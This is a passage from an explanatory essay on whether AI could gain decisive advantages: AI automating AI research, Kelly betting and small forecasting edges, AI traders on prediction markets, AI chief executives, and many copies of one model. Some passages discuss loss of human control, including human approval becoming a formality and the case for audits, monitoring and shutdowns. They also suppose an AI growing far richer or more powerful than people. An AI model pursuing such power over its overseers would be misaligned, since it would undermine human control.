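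The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it includes measurements, and executives have a reason to make their models sound impressive. However, the report also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff. Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might do a growing share of the work without pushing progress above its old trend. The lab also released three more models after Argon, so the situation may have changed between October and the interview.

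OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the staffing answer means that a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a big gain for a tool but well short of Amodei's tenfold, and users may misjudge how much the agents help. The agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours also rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

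More work by agents doesn't always produce more finished products. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code written but not the amount of software shipped. Slashdot attributes this to the time people need to review the code. Some companies will want to keep human review despite the delay. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Kavukcuoglu said Google would retain human oversight because of concerns about losing control.

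If people did hand AI research over to AI, each generation could in theory build the next one sooner. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems such accelerating growth normally runs into friction and levels off, following an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when AI progress would level off, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

### Repeating research and inventing it

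Researchers also use benchmarks to test AI's research skills directly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these benchmarks may not show how much research AI automates. They propose also tracking other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital.

One benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But the systems didn't have to decide what to study or find a method that worked, because the original researchers had already done both.

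In a harder test, a model would try to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The model's score could be the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. The test would work only for models that hadn't seen the human method, since others might repeat it.

Such a test would be somewhat unfair to the models, because whoever set it would choose a method that had succeeded, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have come up with it either. Giving the problem to several human teams as well would be fairer. Someone would also have to check what the models wrote about their own results, which would add to the wait.

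### A fast search and a slow experiment

In biology, AI could greatly speed up one step and hardly change the next. Suppose 1,000 AI agents search DNA databases for 20 hours and find a new enzyme system. That is 20,000 hours of work in total. If an agent does about as much in an hour as a person does, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to do the same search.

The search is fast because other people have already collected the DNA and put it into databases. Finding out what the system does is slower, because biologists usually have to make the enzymes and test how they act on DNA or in living cells. Suppose the lab work takes three years. A project that would have taken one person 13 years then takes three, so it is only about four times faster, even though the search went thousands of times faster.

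## Can small advantages add up to decisive ones?

A casino keeps an average of only 2.7 cents of every dollar bet on single-zero roulette, but it makes money reliably because people keep betting. Similarly, an AI that was only slightly more accurate than the best people might become far richer or more powerful than they are if it could use that advantage often enough.

### Winning 54% of the time

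Suppose you can bet at even odds as often as you like, and you win 54% of your bets. If you stake everything each time, a single loss ruins you. If you stake a dollar each time, your money grows slowly. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake to make money grow fastest in the long run. For even-money bets, the best share of your money to stake is

f = 2p − 1,

where p is your chance of winning. Here that is 8%. A win multiplies your money by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.92, so the average growth per bet, measured as a logarithm, is

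0.54 × ln(1.08) + 0.46 × ln(0.92) ≈ 0.0032.

At this rate your money typically doubles every 216 bets, and after 1,000 bets you have about 25 times what you started with.

| Bets won | Best stake | Bets needed to double | Typical result after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | about 3,500 | 1.2 times the starting sum |
| 54% | 8% | 216 | 25 times |
| 58% | 16% | 54 | 380,000 times |

The growth rate rises roughly with the square of the edge, so going from 54% to 58% quadruples it. Yet these are small differences in accuracy. Correctly saying 54% instead of 50% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.04², or 0.0016. Even if the forecasting ceiling is as low as Scott Alexander's lowest guess, an AI would win about 64% of its bets against a market that said 50%.

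The 25-fold gain is typical but not certain. Someone who wins 54% of the time still has about an 11% chance of being behind after 1,000 bets. The size of the stakes matters too. With the same forecasts, a person who staked 20% of their current money on each bet would typically lose more than 98% of what they started with. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) similarly found, in a small test of AI agents on prediction markets, that better rules for choosing bets, setting stakes and limiting risk improved the results considerably even though the forecasts stayed the same.

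### What the arithmetic assumes

The bets have to be independent. Suppose they come in groups of ten that win or lose together, such as ten bets on the same election. Then 1,000 bets count as only 100 independent ones, and the typical gain falls from 25-fold to 38%. A bettor who overlooked this and staked 8% of their money on each bet would have 80% of it on one election.

A small advantage also needs many bets to become decisive. A country with a 54% chance of winning a single war has hardly any advantage. But if a contest has 1,000 independent rounds and the side that wins more of them wins overall, a 54% chance of winning each round gives a 99.4% chance of winning the contest.

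Finally, small advantages add up only if opponents don't adapt. If other bettors notice that an event has a 54% chance, they will push the price of a contract that pays a dollar if it happens from 50 cents to 54, and the edge disappears. For this reason, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests thinking of markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to vanish once people start to exploit it.

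Many useful advantages don't depend on an opponent, though. If a hundred changes each make a computer program 1% faster, the program becomes 2.7 times as fast, and it stays that fast even if every competitor copies the changes.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

AI forecasters have made money by betting on their predictions. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Hindustan Times gives the figure as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, which bets when its AI's forecasts differ from the market's, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. FutureSearch came fifth in that summer's Metaculus Cup, while Preseen missed the top five, so higher profits don't always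 mean greater accuracy.

A gain like Summer's doesn't require extraordinary forecasts. A bettor who wins 54% of even-money bets and uses Kelly's stakes would typically need about 3,400 bets, or 16 a day. But the last bets would be about $155,000 each, and it can be hard to find anyone to take the other side of a bet that large without moving the price.

It doesn't necessarily require skill either. If 1.5 million people each staked $35, and then all their winnings, on 16 fair coin tosses in a row, about 23 of them would finish with $2.3 million. We would hear about the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history whether it came from skill or luck, because it is so unusual. A record of all Summer's bets would be much better evidence of skill or luck than the total.

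People can make this much too. Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) reports that Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund employee, made nearly $2 million on Kalshi this year. Almost half came from a single bet that Jensen Huang would return as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?* says Dorsey had studied photographs from a company meeting and television interviews with the US Treasury secretary. The contract's price rose from under 20 cents to over 90 within hours. His research may well have been excellent, but one bet can't show how often such research pays off.

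Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, examined 1.54 million accounts on Polymarket, another prediction market. About 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of all the profits. They also used simulations to check how well statistical tests tell skill from luck. Between 12.5% and 39.4% of the traders identified as skilled had only been lucky when the test left out the links between events, compared with less than 1% when it included them.

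A few traders do seem to have real skill. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studied Polymarket accounts that had repeatedly bet on when events would happen, and estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of them were skilled at timing. Almost none were skilled at predicting whether the events would happen.

The most active traders rely on tiny edges. In Kalshi's election markets, people who made only one trade lost 56 cents per dollar traded, while those who made more than 5,000 gained 1.5 cents (*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*). These frequent traders were 0.2% of users but accounted for 79% of the money traded. Part of the pattern may arise because people who lose stop trading. Still, a gain of 1.5 cents per dollar is enough to live on if you trade constantly. Globes' *הסחרור של פולימרקט* describes a former professional poker player who makes 60 trades a minute.

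AI doesn't automatically have an edge. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. On Polymarket, where the models could search the whole site for good bets, they lost an average of only 1.1% over a shorter period. These models are now out of date and had only basic tools, but their losses help balance stories about winners.

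Even a real edge may not last. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told The Straits Times that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets and leave little profit for ordinary bettors. Once all serious bettors have equally good AI, they can't make much money from one another. They may still be far more accurate than any unaided person, but everyone who reads the prices will share the benefit of that accuracy.

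### Would an AI make a better chief executive?

Many important decisions are very different from a long series of bets. For example, a chief executive may choose a strategy once and wait years to see whether it works. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI will have little advantage in such decisions.

Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that nobody can assess until they have been tried. Even the best forecasts become no better than a simple rule of thumb when they look far enough ahead. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but AI chief executives to have a much smaller advantage, if any. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of a lead over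 a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick thinking were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

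This is weak evidence, and Edelman has agreed that it might be the weakest point in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charm and stamina. The best one in a thousand candidates overall would then average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. Intelligence would matter as much as any other trait, but the top candidates wouldn't be exceptionally intelligent. In the Swedish figures, the heads of large companies also scored higher than the heads of small ones, who were only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

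AI Impacts accepts that an unpredictable world reduces the value of extra intelligence, but thinks this shows only that AI's lead in strategy may be smaller than people expect, not that it is close to zero.

Another objection is that the long run isn't always harder to predict. The weather returns to its averages, but wealth and technology can keep growing. When a reader of the essay made this point, Barak replied that a fairly simple rule can capture the predictable part of such growth, and that the rest is noise. The betting example partly supports both of them. Someone who wins 54% of bets can't be confident about the next one, but has a 99.8% chance of being ahead after 5,000. Kelly's rule is indeed simple enough for anyone to follow. But the edge comes from better short-term forecasts, so an AI that was better only at short-term tasks could still have a large long-term advantage.

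Another reader pointed out that an AI with no advantage in elaborate long-term plans wouldn't need to make them. It could choose simple plans that rely on what it does best, such as breaking into computers.

Barak and Edelman's best answer to both objections is that people will also be able to use AI for short-term tasks. Their human chief executive can use AI to place the same bets and defend the same computers. This answer holds only if a person with AI can do about as well as the AI alone.

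### When the person adds nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor care about power rather than intelligence, so they compare AI with people who use AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate with their knowledge and tools. If AI is one more such tool, it makes people more powerful instead of overtaking them. Where a task such as controlling a nuclear reactor needs superhuman speed, people can build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

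But Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for chess, and its history shows how a partnership between people and machines can end. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player has a computer. He told Verdict that collaboration between humans and machines was the future. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines did consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the people would no longer contribute anything.

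A person improves on a machine only if they can tell when to overrule it. Suppose the two disagree on 20 decisions, and the machine is right on 15 of them and the person on the other 5. The person can help by recognising those 5 cases. If they can't, then each time they overrule the machine, they are three times as likely to make the decision worse as to make it better.

Someone who always copies a chess engine's moves plays exactly as well as the engine, so Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that AI is no better at chess than a person with AI. But the person's own skill makes no difference in this case, because an eight-year-old copying the moves would do just as well as Kasparov copying them.

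Other tasks resemble chess if the machine has all the relevant facts, the goal is clear, and the machine is much better than the person at choosing what to do. Planning routes for delivery vans is probably one such task, and diagnosis from written notes may be another. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who worked through written cases scored 74% without the AI model GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Real medicine is less like chess, because someone has to examine the patient and find out what treatment they want.

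Speed can make a task resemble chess even when people have good judgment. The former poker player on Kalshi changes his quotes 30 times a second, so he can't approve each one. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every decision, either the approval becomes a formality or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer controls such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns. With these, people could still decide what a machine is for, even if they no longer improve its decisions.

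People are likely to remain useful for longer where they have information an AI lacks, or where the goal is in dispute. An AI can calculate what a new swimming pool would cost, but the town still has to decide whether it wants one. Customers and governments may also trust a company more if its chief executive is human, which could give it a real advantage even if an AI makes most of the decisions.

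### Many copies of the same mind

AI could also gain a decisive advantage through numbers, without any improvement in skill. A LessWrong reader imagined ten trillion human-level minds, each running at a hundred times human speed. Together, they would do about 125,000 times as much thinking as all eight billion people can.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky similarly argues that an imaginary machine that copies people instantly would make the world economy grow explosively. The copies could do the work needed to support more copies, so growth would lead to more growth. The human workforce can't grow this quickly because it takes about twenty years to raise and educate each new worker.

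Having many copies helps most when they can try different things and easily check what works. If each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of solving it. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent. For example, a thousand copies of KataGo would all have been vulnerable to the same ring of stones.

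For the same reason, averaging many copies' forecasts improves them only up to a point. Suppose a model's error about the odds adds 0.01 to its Brier score, and half of that comes from mistakes that all the copies share. With n copies, the average forecast has an error of

0.005 + 0.005/n.

Ten copies reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.0055, but a million can't get it below 0.005.

Copies are more useful when they work on different questions. One forecaster who finds a single 54% bet each day needs about seven months to double their money. A hundred copies that each find one a day could do it in just over two days if the bets were independent and could be settled one after another, but they would soon have trouble finding people willing to bet against them.
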